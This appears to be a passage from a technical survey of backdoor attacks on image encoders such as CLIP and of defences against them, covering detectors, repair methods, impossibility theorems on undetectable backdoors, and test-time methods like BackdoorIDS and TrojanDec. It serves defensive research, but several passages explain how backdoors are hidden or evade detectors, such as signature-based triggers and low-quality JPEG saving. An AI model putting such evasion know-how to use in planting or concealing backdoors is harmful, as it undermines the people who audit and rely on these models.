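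With a ResNet-50 image encoder, SLOF's AUROC was at least 0.97 against all ten attacks in the study. With a ViT-B/16, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.99 and was lowest against an attack that adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target. A developer can use the ResNet-50 to filter the data and then train any other encoder on what remains.

Huang and colleagues also used a related score to remove the most suspicious 10% of the data, then retrained the ResNet-50 version. ASR fell below 1% for most attacks, with little change in accuracy. Scoring the images took 15 minutes on four GPUs, but the defence also requires training CLIP twice, which takes about 100 GPU-hours each time.

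The detector also found an apparently unintentional backdoor. Near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appear 798 times in Conceptual Captions. Huang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger from a public OpenCLIP model trained on a larger dataset of the same kind, and pasting it on ImageNet images gave an ASR of 99%. Screening for backdoors is useful even for developers who don't expect an attack.

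### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

DECREE, by Feng and colleagues, uses gradients computed from an encoder's weights to search for a trigger. It also needs unlabelled images, which don't have to come from the encoder's training data.

DECREE stamps the same pattern $t$ on every image $x$, using a mask $m$ that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. It looks for the smallest mask that gives all the stamped images almost the same representation:

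$$\min_{m,\,t}\ \|m\|_1 \quad\text{so that the average of } s\big(f(x'_p), f(x'_q)\big) \text{ is above } 0.99$$

Here $x'_p$ and $x'_q$ are any two stamped images and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. A small pattern is enough to produce this effect in a backdoored encoder, while a clean one should need a much larger pattern. DECREE reports a backdoor if $\|m\|_1$ is less than a tenth of its largest possible value.

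Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, 333 of which had been backdoored with BadEncoder or Carlini and Terzis's method. It missed three of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. Each scan took about 20 seconds on small networks. But the test included only strong backdoors. Those planted by BadEncoder, for example, had to have an attack success rate of at least 99%.

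Attackers can evade DECREE by making triggered images less similar to one another. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the attack escaped detection but its ASR dropped from 99.9% to 69.9%, which they took as a sign that evasion weakens an attack. DRUPE later evaded DECREE without such a loss, so the drop was specific to the attack Feng and colleagues used.

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) is designed for poisoning attacks that DECREE tends to miss. It runs some unlabelled images through the encoder and estimates how many clusters their representations form. For each cluster, it then looks for a trigger by adjusting a pattern until adding it to images from other clusters moves their representations close to that cluster. It searches once for the smallest possible pattern and once for the faintest. An encoder is suspect if one cluster needs a much smaller or fainter pattern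 than the others.

SSL-Cleanse correctly classified 81% of 1,200 encoders, half of which had backdoors planted with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL. It wrongly flagged about 15% of the clean encoders trained on ImageNet-100. Zheng and colleagues report that DECREE's accuracy on these attacks is about 50%, no better than guessing.

### A later test of DECREE and the density detector

Chen and colleagues compared several detectors using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a detector ranks four images from most to least suspicious, and the first and third carry the trigger. Precision, the share of images so far that carry the trigger, is 1/1 at the first image and 2/3 at the third. AUPRC is roughly the average of these two values, here 0.83. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of all images that carry the trigger, or 0.5 if half of them do.

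| Attack | Density detector (AUPRC) | DECREE (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| BadCLIP | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| SSL-Backdoor | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| CTRL | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| BLTO | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| BadEncoder | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| DRUPE | 0.79 | 0.47 |

Both detectors did very well against Carlini and Terzis's attack and little better than guessing against SSL-Backdoor. The density detector depends on poisoned images being rare, and about half the images in this test were triggered. It also did poorly in a second test with 1% of the data poisoned, where it found only 8.5% of SSL-Backdoor's images after removing up to a tenth of the data. Removing a tenth at random would have found about 10%.

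Whether density detection works seems to depend on how the attack connects the trigger with the target, rather than on what the trigger looks like. In Huang and colleagues' study, the attacker put BLTO's trigger on CLIP images and gave them captions naming the target, and SLOF's AUROC was 0.94 or higher. Chen and colleagues tested BLTO on an encoder trained without captions, and the density detector scored no better than chance. Attacks without captions often put the trigger on pictures of the target. If the target is a banana, for example, a poisoned picture has many clean banana pictures nearby and isn't isolated. This would also explain the low AUROC on CLIP when the captions already named the target.

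DECREE's results are harder to interpret because it classifies whole encoders, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they made it score single images. Feng and colleagues found that it could identify encoders backdoored by BadEncoder almost perfectly. Its result of 0.48 against the same attack in Chen and colleagues' tests doesn't contradict this, because detecting that an encoder has a backdoor doesn't necessarily reveal which incoming images trigger it.

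### What pseudo-labels can miss

Pseudo-labels remove the need for human labels but still restrict a defence to a fixed set of classes. The clusters come from one collection of images, and every image has to belong to one of them. If SSL-Cleanse uses photographs of animals and vehicles, none of its clusters represents traffic signs. It therefore does not search for a trigger that makes images resemble a stop sign, although a later user may need to detect one.

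The number of clusters also matters, because a trigger that turns dogs into wolves changes no pseudo-label if one cluster contains both. When Zheng and colleagues estimated the number of clusters in ImageNet-100 with a standard method, they got 20 instead of 100, and SSL-Cleanse's accuracy dropped to about 50%. Their own method, which smooths the scores for neighbouring numbers of clusters, gave the correct number and an accuracy of 80%, but for images from the web there is no correct number to check the estimate against.

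PatchSearch has less trouble with this because it uses many more clusters than there are classes and takes them from the poisoned data itself. Tejankar and colleagues added poisoned photographs of one kind of food, which wasn't among the original 100 classes, to ImageNet-100 and then built a classifier for 101 kinds of food. PatchSearch still reduced ASR from 63% to less than 1%. A test-time defence lacks this advantage because an incoming image may show something absent from the data the defender clustered.

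### When the trigger isn't a small patch

PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture. It still reduced ASR from 40% to less than 1% when Tejankar and colleagues pasted five copies of the trigger on each poisoned image, covering about a quarter of the image. The defender can choose the size of the patch to cut out by trying several sizes and keeping the one whose poison scores vary most relative to their average.

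Frequency triggers such as CTRL's break the assumption because they cover the whole image. A cut-out patch contains only a faint part of the pattern, and pasting it on another image may do little. DECREE also has trouble with these triggers because it judges a pattern by its area. A faint pattern across the whole image counts as large, which DECREE treats as a sign of a clean encoder. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that DECREE may fail on such triggers.

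SSL-Cleanse also searches for faint patterns. On ImageNet-100 it found 42 to 46 of every 50 encoders with CTRL's backdoor, compared with 34 to 38 of every 50 with SSL-Backdoor's visible patch. But it looks for one pattern that works on every image. BLTO and GhostEncoder generate a different change for each image, so there may be no such pattern to find.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tried two triggers that vary with the input and found that they hardly worked on encoders. It was therefore reasonable to ignore such triggers at the time, but the INACTIVE attack has since used one successfully and evaded DECREE.

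### Repairing the encoder

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it without knowing where it is. The simplest way is to fine-tune the whole encoder on clean, labelled images from their task. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests, this reduced SSL-Backdoor's ASR from 35% to 14%, still above the clean encoder's rate of less than 1%. Fine-tuning also produces a separate encoder for each task, which defeats the purpose of sharing one.

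CleanCLIP repairs CLIP models by fine-tuning them, but BadCLIP exposed its limitations. MIMIC, SSLDefender and Mudjacking repair encoders through distillation or further training.

In distillation, the user trains a new encoder (the student) to reproduce the suspect encoder's representations of clean images. The student never sees the trigger, so it has little opportunity to learn what the trigger does. It needs many images to learn everything else, however. Saha and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-100 with a MoCo v2 encoder:

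| Clean images, as a share of the training set | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 50.1% | 34.0% |
| 25% | 44.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 38.3% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 32.1% | 1.1% |

A few images were enough to remove the backdoor, but the student lost much of the original encoder's ability. On the same attack, PatchSearch reduced ASR to 1.0% with 49.4% accuracy and used no clean images, but it needed the whole training set.

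Repair is easier if the defender has reconstructed the trigger. After SSL-Cleanse finds a trigger, it trains a copy of the encoder to represent images containing the trigger as the original encoder represents the same images without it. This cut ASR below 2% in every test and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The repair took seven minutes on ImageNet-100. However, it depends on the detector finding the trigger, and on that dataset the detector failed to find it for about a fifth of the backdoored encoders.

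Decomp repairs the representation of each incoming image instead of the weights. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits CLIP's representation into a sum of contributions from parts of the network, including attention heads, which combine information from different areas of the image, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each area separately.

The Decomp paper reports that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads in the last layer, and that some heads there keep working normally. Decomp can therefore correct the contributions of the affected heads, or reject an image if too many are affected. Triggers spread over the whole image mainly affect the multilayer perceptrons in several late layers, so a defence that examines only the heads is less suited to them. Decomp works at test time, but the defender needs access to the encoder's internals.

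### Who can use these defences

The organisation that trains an encoder, the host that runs it for others and the downstream user can each meet different requirements of these defences. The density detector, ASSET and PatchSearch all train an encoder on the suspect data, so anyone who uses them has that encoder's weights.

| Defence | Labels or pseudo-labels | Clean data | Original training data | Suspect encoder's weights | Assumed trigger | Who could use it |
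|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch | Pseudo-labels | None | All of it | Trains its own encoder | Small patch | Trainer |
| ASSET | None | About 1,000 images | All of it | Trains its own encoder | Any | Trainer |
| Density detector | None, but uses captions | None | All of it | Trains its own encoder | Any, if poisoned images are isolated | Trainer |
| DECREE | None | Some unlabelled images | Not needed | Yes | Small, fixed pattern | Anyone with the weights |
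| SSL-Cleanse | Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled images, about 10% as many as in the training set | Not needed | Yes | Small or faint fixed pattern | Anyone with the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Labels | Images for the task | Not needed | Yes | Any | User with the weights |
| Distillation | None | Many unlabelled images | Not needed | No, representations are enough | Any | Anyone who can afford to train an encoder |

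The trainer has the most defences available, but they help only if the trainer is honest. A user can't verify a provider's claim that it filtered the data. Even an honest trainer may hesitate, because filtering the data and retraining roughly doubles the cost of training.

A host that didn't train the encoder is in much the same position as a user who downloaded it. Both can run DECREE, SSL-Cleanse or Decomp, but none of these reliably covers the full range of triggers. A host could scan an encoder once for all its customers, though they would again have to trust the result.

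Customers who receive only the encoder's output vectors can use almost none of these defences. They could in principle use distillation, but they would have to train a replacement for the encoder they are paying for and accept lower accuracy. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) treats it as typical that defenders of systems built on a frozen CLIP encoder have no access to weights, gradients or clean validation images.

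## What a black-box test-time defence must do, and what theory rules out

A black-box defender at test time has one image $x$, which may carry a trigger, and can query a suspect encoder $\tilde f$. A detector must return a verdict, "triggered" or "clean". A purifier must return a repaired representation $\hat z$, close to the one an honest encoder would give the same image without the trigger. A good defence has to meet seven requirements:

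- *No labels.* An encoder serves many tasks, so the defender has no fixed list of classes to check.
- *No knowledge of the trigger.* The defence should work against patches, faint patterns and triggers that vary from image to image. Liu, Wang and Jia (2025), in *TrojanDec*, present a black-box defence that falls short here because it assumes a patch. They justify this by pointing out that patches are easy to use in the physical world.
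- *No training data.* This includes clean images from the same source as the encoder's training data.
- *Few false alarms.* This matters because most incoming images are clean.
- *The right answer.* Moving a triggered dog away from "banana" helps little if the classifier then calls it a truck.
- *Acceptable cost.* The defence runs on every image, and the provider may charge for every query. It must also cost much less than training a new encoder, since a defender who could afford that wouldn't need the suspect one.
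- *Resistance to an adaptive attacker.* Attackers can read about a defence and design their triggers around it.

A detector can meet all of these except the right answer, which only a purifier can supply.

### Why the representation alone isn't enough

Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a dog, $x_t$ is a photograph of a banana, and the attacker has made $\tilde f(x \oplus e)$ exactly equal to $\tilde f(x_t)$. The defender gets the same vector $z$ for the triggered dog and the clean banana. Any rule that uses only $z$ must therefore flag both images or neither. A purifier that uses only $z$ must give both images the same repaired vector, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

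The argument also applies to groups of images. If the representations of triggered images have the same distribution as those of clean banana images, a rule that catches 90% of the triggered images also flags 90% of the clean banana images. When bananas make up 1% of clean images, this adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so the average looks good even though the system is almost useless for bananas.

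Existing attacks don't always match the target this closely. For example, Beatrix could detect BadEncoder's tightly clustered representations but mostly missed DRUPE's. So a detector that examines only the vector can work, but only against attacks that leave this kind of trace.

The defender also has the image, and the evidence of the attack is that a picture of a dog gets the vector of a banana. To recognise this mismatch, the defender needs some idea of what vector a dog should get, and can't trust the suspect encoder to provide it.

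In *DEFUSE*, Chen and colleagues express this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{triggered} \mid x, z) \propto P(x \mid \text{triggered}, z)\; P(\text{triggered} \mid z)$$

Chen and colleagues treat the last factor as constant, which assumes that the representation alone provides no evidence of a trigger. All the evidence must then come from how well the image fits its representation. Estimating the other factor directly would require triggered images, which the defender doesn't have. Their method instead estimates how likely the image would be if no trigger had affected its representation, and treats a low likelihood as suspicious.

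### What the defender can add

The defender can get the missing information by sending altered copies of the image to the same encoder, by using a model of what images look like, or by consulting a second encoder.

Comparing an image with altered copies of itself requires only the suspect encoder. If covering one corner of the image changes its representation from that of a banana to that of a dog, that corner probably contains a trigger. This assumes that some alteration disables the trigger while leaving most of the content intact, and that the encoder then represents the image normally. The alterations must also be hard to predict. Liu and colleagues warn that if TrojanDec always covered parts of the image with the same pattern, an attacker could use that pattern as the trigger. They therefore fill each covered area with random pixel values.

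An image generator can turn a representation back into a picture. If the photograph shows a dog and the generated picture shows a banana, something is wrong. The defender needs a trustworthy generator, a mostly clean set of images for adapting it to the suspect encoder, and representations that retain enough information to show what the picture contains. Because a representation discards much of the layout and detail, the generated picture can differ from the photograph in almost every pixel even when both show the same dog. DEFUSE therefore also relies on a reference encoder, such as DINOv2, to compare the two pictures.

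The need for mostly clean images is not easy to meet. Chen and colleagues give Conceptual Captions as an example of a collection the defender could use, but Huang and colleagues linked the repeated birthday-cake pictures in that dataset to a backdoor.

A second encoder can show more directly how an image would be represented without the backdoor. Different encoders use different coordinates, so the defender must first learn from clean images how their vectors correspond. This works only if the encoders' representations of ordinary images agree. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues found substantial agreement among independently trained recognition models. Untrained networks with the same architectures showed almost none, so the agreement comes from training.

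The reference encoder must also be clean and react differently to the trigger, but two encoders trained on overlapping web data might both have learned from the same poisoned images. The attacker's choice of target matters too, because Chen and colleagues prove only that their method can separate matching representations from randomly mismatched ones, such as one encoder's representation of a dog and another's of a teapot. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who makes an encoder represent dogs as wolves, which creates a smaller mismatch than a typical random pair.

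### Backdoors that no test in advance can find

Testing an encoder thoroughly before use does not always remove the need for a test-time defence. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such testing can completely fail to detect a backdoor.

In a simple version of the backdoor, the attacker divides an input's numbers into $n$ groups and adds a hidden check to the model. The check compares whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values with a secret pattern. For a randomly chosen pattern, any given input matches in all $n$ groups with probability $2^{-n}$, which for $n = 100$ is less than one in $10^{30}$. An attacker who knows the pattern can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group. The model gives the attacker's chosen output on inputs that match and behaves exactly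 like the original on all others.

Someone who saw enough triggered inputs could work out the secret pattern. The full construction therefore uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can verify. The trigger is a valid signature of the rest of the input. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

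The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model, and no polynomial-time test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from the original. The theorem covers models that output a label or a single number, but the same construction should work for encoders, which could return the target's vector whenever the signature is valid.

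The theorem doesn't settle whether test-time defence is possible, because its tester has to find a triggered input, whereas a test-time defender is given one. The basic signature backdoor is easy to expose once a triggered image arrives. Changing any part of the image or the signature almost certainly makes the signature invalid, so the encoder produces its normal outputs for altered copies. If it represents a photograph as a banana but all the slightly altered copies as a dog, the defender can flag the photograph and recover the right answer.

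Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can make the backdoor less fragile by using error-correcting codes, which allow a damaged message to be recovered. The backdoor would then survive changes much smaller than the trigger.

They also analyse a defence that adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the outputs. It provably prevents small triggers from having much effect and needs only a constant number of queries. But the noise has to be much larger than the change made by the trigger, and more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender uses can choose a trigger large enough to withstand it.

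The 2022 paper also describes backdoors that remain hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but only in networks with one hidden layer of random features. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack makes small changes to the classifier's final layers along a secret direction and hides them under random noise. Finding the changes is at least as hard as Sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem that researchers believe has no efficient solution in the relevant range.

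On CIFAR-10, their attack success rate was between 93.5% and 99.6% for three types of network. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 in telling backdoored models from clean ones, where random guessing gives 0. However, the attack lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

This result is also about inspecting a model before use, and the attack leaves the feature encoder unchanged. It is a warning to people who download whole classifiers, but it doesn't show that anyone can hide a similar backdoor in an encoder's own weights. Choudhary and colleagues describe two other extensions of the 2022 work. Kalavasis and colleagues' method covers arbitrary neural networks but relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still impractical. Ngo and colleagues apply the signature method to image classification.

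### When a trigger is just another feature

Backdoors are also hard to define. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary learned feature.

Researchers pasted computer-generated hats on some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on these pictures tended to label other animals and objects as cats when they had a hat. Every poisoned image was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, so it is unclear why a detector should flag it.

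An attacker may not need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the picture "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most planted backdoors, including small patches that work as triggers in models trained on clean data.

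Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something, and that each common assumption gives the defence a way to fail:

| What the defence assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images have separable representations | The attacker designs the poisoned images to blend in |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The attacker uses something like a hat |
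| Poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones | The attacker poisons images without changing their correct labels |
| Common features are enough to learn the task | Some important features appear in only a few images |

They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, meaning that adding one more example with that feature changes the model's outputs more than it would for any other feature. If some natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger. The resulting defence needs the training data and applies to supervised classifiers, so a black-box defender can't use it.

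The argument itself does apply at test time. A defence that compares an image with its representation assumes that the image has one correct meaning, but a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball can reasonably be represented near dogs or near tennis balls. Two clean encoders might represent such a picture differently, which would cause a false alarm. If both had learned to focus on the ball, their representations would match and the defence would miss a natural trigger. Missing it may be acceptable when the aim is to detect tampering, but the downstream classifier will still misclassify the dog.

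### Detecting the triggered input itself

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, directly address the case that the 2022 theorem leaves open. They worked at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, and were interested in backdoors as an analogy for AI systems that behave well in training but not elsewhere. They define the problem as a game:

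1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$. Each function labels every input 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects one input $x^*$ from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

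With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "label 1 if the image is brighter than $c$" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single image either label, but can't label the darker of two images 1 and the brighter one 0.

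The defender labels a set of random inputs with the suspect function, uses these examples to predict the label of the incoming image, and repeats the process with new examples. If most of the predictions differ from the label that the suspect function gives the image, the defender flags it. Each set of examples must be small enough that it probably contains no inputs that the backdoored function mislabels.

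Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects at most one input in a million. The proof then uses sets of about 200,000 examples and shows that the defender loses at most about 1.5% of the time. If the backdoor can affect one input in a thousand, each set can contain only about 200 examples, and the proof no longer guarantees that the defender does better than guessing. The VC dimension of neural networks generally grows with the number of weights, so for a large encoder the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

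Christiano and colleagues allow the defender to read the whole function, but this strategy uses only its outputs. It would therefore suit a black-box defender, except that its running time grows exponentially. They prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. They also found a much faster method for decision trees, which checks how deep in the tree the input ends up, but it requires reading the model.

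If one-way functions and secure program obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes almost anything a computer can compute in a reasonable time. In the proof, the attacker takes a function whose outputs look random, reverses its output on the trigger, and obfuscates the program to hide this change.

The impossibility result also applies to black-box defenders, because a defender who can read a function can also query it. But it doesn't rule out a defender with a trusted second encoder or image model. In the proof, the defender has no other way to predict the honest output on the trigger. An honest encoder's representation of a dog is much more predictable, because other encoders have also learned to recognise dogs.

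The positive results are also hard to apply to real attacks on encoders because the trigger in the game is drawn at random from ordinary inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses a pattern and adds it to any image. Christiano and colleagues need the random trigger because an attacker who could choose it in advance could swap the roles of the honest and backdoored functions, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart. For images, knowing that a picture shows a dog would help distinguish the two functions, but the defender in the game has no such knowledge.

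### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A purifier doesn't need to know whether an image carries a trigger if it can safely treat every image the same way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is sometimes possible with only query access to the model.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions. To find $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and has the program add $x + u$ and $y - u$. For 17 + 25 modulo 100 with $u = 40$, the program computes 17 + 40 = 57, then 25 − 40 = 85, and then 57 + 85 = 42. Repeating this with other values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user doesn't need to find out which questions the program gets wrong.

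The same approach works for models that predict a number, if the true relationship is close to linear. To find the output for a suspicious input $x^*$, the defender draws two random points on a line through $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extrapolates linearly from the two outputs to $x^*$. The defender chooses the points so that each looks like an ordinary random input on its own. If the model is accurate on most such inputs, a backdoor at $x^*$ has little influence on the estimate. The defender repeats the process and takes the median of the estimates.

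The guarantee requires querying points far from $x^*$. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt a model's outputs on every input close to $x^*$ without noticeably reducing its average accuracy. Averaging over noisy copies of $x^*$ would then give a stable but wrong answer. The same objection applies to any defence that relies on slightly altered copies of the incoming image, although existing attacks may not corrupt every nearby input.

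For linear functions, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input values $n$. But the basic method amplifies the model's errors. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, it requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the model's error would have to be about 3 million times smaller than the error allowed in the final answer. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a more elaborate method reduces the amplification from a factor of about $n$ to about $n^{9/10}$, which for this image is still about 46,000, ignoring constant factors.

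Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials, where errors grow even faster, and for some functions of binary inputs, including shallow decision trees. The guarantees for linear functions and polynomials also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a convex region. Photographs are not spread this way, since a random array of pixels looks like static. The representation of a photograph is also unlikely to be close to a simple polynomial in its pixels.

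They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every function. If the true function has no structure, knowing its value at some points doesn't help predict it at others, and removing a backdoor through queries takes about as much data as learning the function from scratch. Images do have structure, but nobody has found a rule like the straight line that would let a defender calculate the correct representation of a dog photograph from the encoder's outputs on unrelated photographs.

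## Altering the image and watching the representation

BackdoorIDS, TrojanDec and PatchProcessing compare an incoming image with altered copies. All three depend on a working trigger dominating the output, so that hiding other parts of the image makes little difference. Once an alteration damages the trigger enough, the encoder's output jumps from the target's representation to one that fits the rest of the image. A clean image's representation should instead change gradually as more of the image is hidden.

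BDMAE, ZIP and SampDetox are purifiers. They also alter the image to break the trigger, but then restore the picture with an image generator.

### BackdoorIDS: masking patch by patch

BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16×16 grid and mask the 256 patches one after another in random order. This gives a series of images with more and more hidden.
2. Encode the first three quarters of the series, about 192 images. The rest show so little that even a clean image's representation changes sharply.
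3. Calculate a clustering radius from the first five representations.
4. Run the clustering method DBSCAN on all the representations, and flag the image if they form more than one cluster.

If $e_0,\dots,e_4$ are the first five representations, the radius is their average cosine distance multiplied by a scaling factor $\gamma$:

$$r = \gamma\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{0\le i<j\le 4}\big(1-s(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

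DBSCAN puts two points in the same cluster if a chain of points connects them with no step longer than $r$. Gaps therefore separate the clusters, and the two ends of a chain can be any distance apart.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 5 and a photograph of a dog carries a banana trigger. The first few masks hardly affect the representation, so the average distance might be 0.001 and the radius 0.005. When the masks break the trigger, the representation jumps by perhaps 0.4, from banana to dog, and DBSCAN finds two clusters. For the same photograph without the trigger, the first five representations might differ by 0.01 on average. The radius is then 0.05, so with later steps of 0.01 to 0.03, DBSCAN finds only one cluster.

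Huang and colleagues tested the method on five backdoored encoders. CA counts flagged clean images as errors.

| Attack | Encoder | TPR | FPR | ASR before and after | CA before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% | 99.5%, 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 99.6%, 6.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
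| BadCLIP | CLIP, vision transformer | 95.84% | 25.76% | 100.0%, 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |
| BadVision | CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% | 99.0%, 3.0% | 85.3, 68.7 (caption score) |

BackdoorIDS caught more triggered images than PatchProcessing and DeDe, the two other detectors in the comparison, on all five encoders. But it lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points on the four classification tasks, mostly because of false alarms.

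The 56% CA reported for DRUPE is doubtful. By the paper's count, the detector left 9,860 of 11,998 clean images unflagged, and the classifier got 78% of those right, which gives a CA of 64% and an FPR of 17.8%. The low TPR for DRUPE is also less serious than it looks, because the attack succeeded on only 49% of the triggered images that the detector missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

Many of the false alarms seem to come from the choice of grid. With an 8×8 grid, FPR for BadCLIP on the vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, while TPR fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. The coarser grid also requires about 48 encodings per image instead of 192. The random order of the masks had little effect, as the standard deviations of TPR and FPR across ten orders were below half a percentage point.

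On a single GPU, detection took about 0.03 seconds per image for the small encoders and 0.2 seconds for CLIP. For LLaVA it took 3.2 seconds, which adds about a third to the model's usual 9.9 seconds. These times depend on encoding the masked copies in parallel on the defender's own hardware. A customer of a commercial interface would pay for almost 200 queries per image.

When Huang and colleagues reduced the JPEG quality setting below 40 out of 100, BackdoorIDS detected none of BadCLIP's triggers on the vision transformer. They attribute this to the loss of fine detail in large images. Against BadEncoder, TPR dropped slightly at a quality of 20, but ASR did not rise because the trigger had stopped working. If BadCLIP's trigger still works on heavily compressed images, an attacker could evade the detector by saving the image at low quality.

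### Is it really zero-shot?

Huang and colleagues call BackdoorIDS zero-shot because it needs no example images, but they chose $\gamma$ empirically, using 5 for the two small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. The difference follows the scale of training rather than the type of network, since CLIP's ResNet-50 also uses 50. An encoder trained on a very large dataset gives the first few masked copies of a clean image very similar representations, so the radius would be too small without a larger $\gamma$.

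The best $\gamma$ is unclear for an encoder that falls between these groups, or one whose provider says nothing about its training. A defender could run clean images through the encoder and raise $\gamma$ until few of them cause an alarm, but a zero-shot method shouldn't need those images. Huang and colleagues found that a large $\gamma$ keeps FPR low and still gives an acceptable TPR, so it is a reasonable default. BackdoorIDS therefore needs some knowledge of the encoder, though none of the trigger.

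### TrojanDec: moving one large mask

TrojanDec, by Liu and colleagues, hides one large square at a time, which suits the patch triggers it assumes. For images of 32×32 pixels, it works as follows:

1. Put a 15×15 mask of random pixels at each of the 324 possible positions in turn.
2. Encode each masked copy and calculate its cosine similarity to the original image's representation.
3. Test whether the 324 similarities form one group or two. Two groups mean that the image carries a trigger.
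4. If it does, take the masked copy least similar to the original, since its mask probably covers the whole trigger. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then fills in the masked area.

In one example from the paper, similarity was mostly below 0.7 for masks that covered at least a quarter of the trigger and mostly above 0.9 for the rest.

To choose between one group and two, TrojanDec uses the gap statistic:

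$$G(K)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log W^*_{K,b}-\log W_K$$

Here $W_K$ measures how far the similarities lie from their group centres when they are split into $K$ groups, and $W^*_{K,b}$ is the same measure for the $b$-th of $B$ artificial sets of evenly spread values. TrojanDec flags the image if $G(2)$ exceeds $G(1)$ by more than a small allowance for chance. Splitting a large set of evenly spread values into two groups cuts $W$ about fourfold, but splitting 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 cuts it 460-fold, which is strong evidence of two groups.

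TrojanDec's reported results are much better than those for BackdoorIDS, although Huang and colleagues didn't compare the two. On small encoders backdoored with BadEncoder, TrojanDec missed at most 1.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged at most 1.0% of clean ones. On Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, it missed at most 1.2% and flagged between 0.1% and 4.2% of clean images, depending on the task. It also worked against poisoned encoders. For CorruptEncoder, it missed 1.3% of triggered images and reduced ASR from 99% to 3%. Detection took 1.9 milliseconds per image on a fast GPU under the default settings.

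Liu and colleagues tried two ways of evading the method. A 16×16 trigger, larger than the mask, raised the share of missed images to between 1.0% and 4.4%. The effect was small because the mask only needs to cover part of the trigger. Placing the trigger at a random position in each image gave miss rates of 0.7% to 3.1%.

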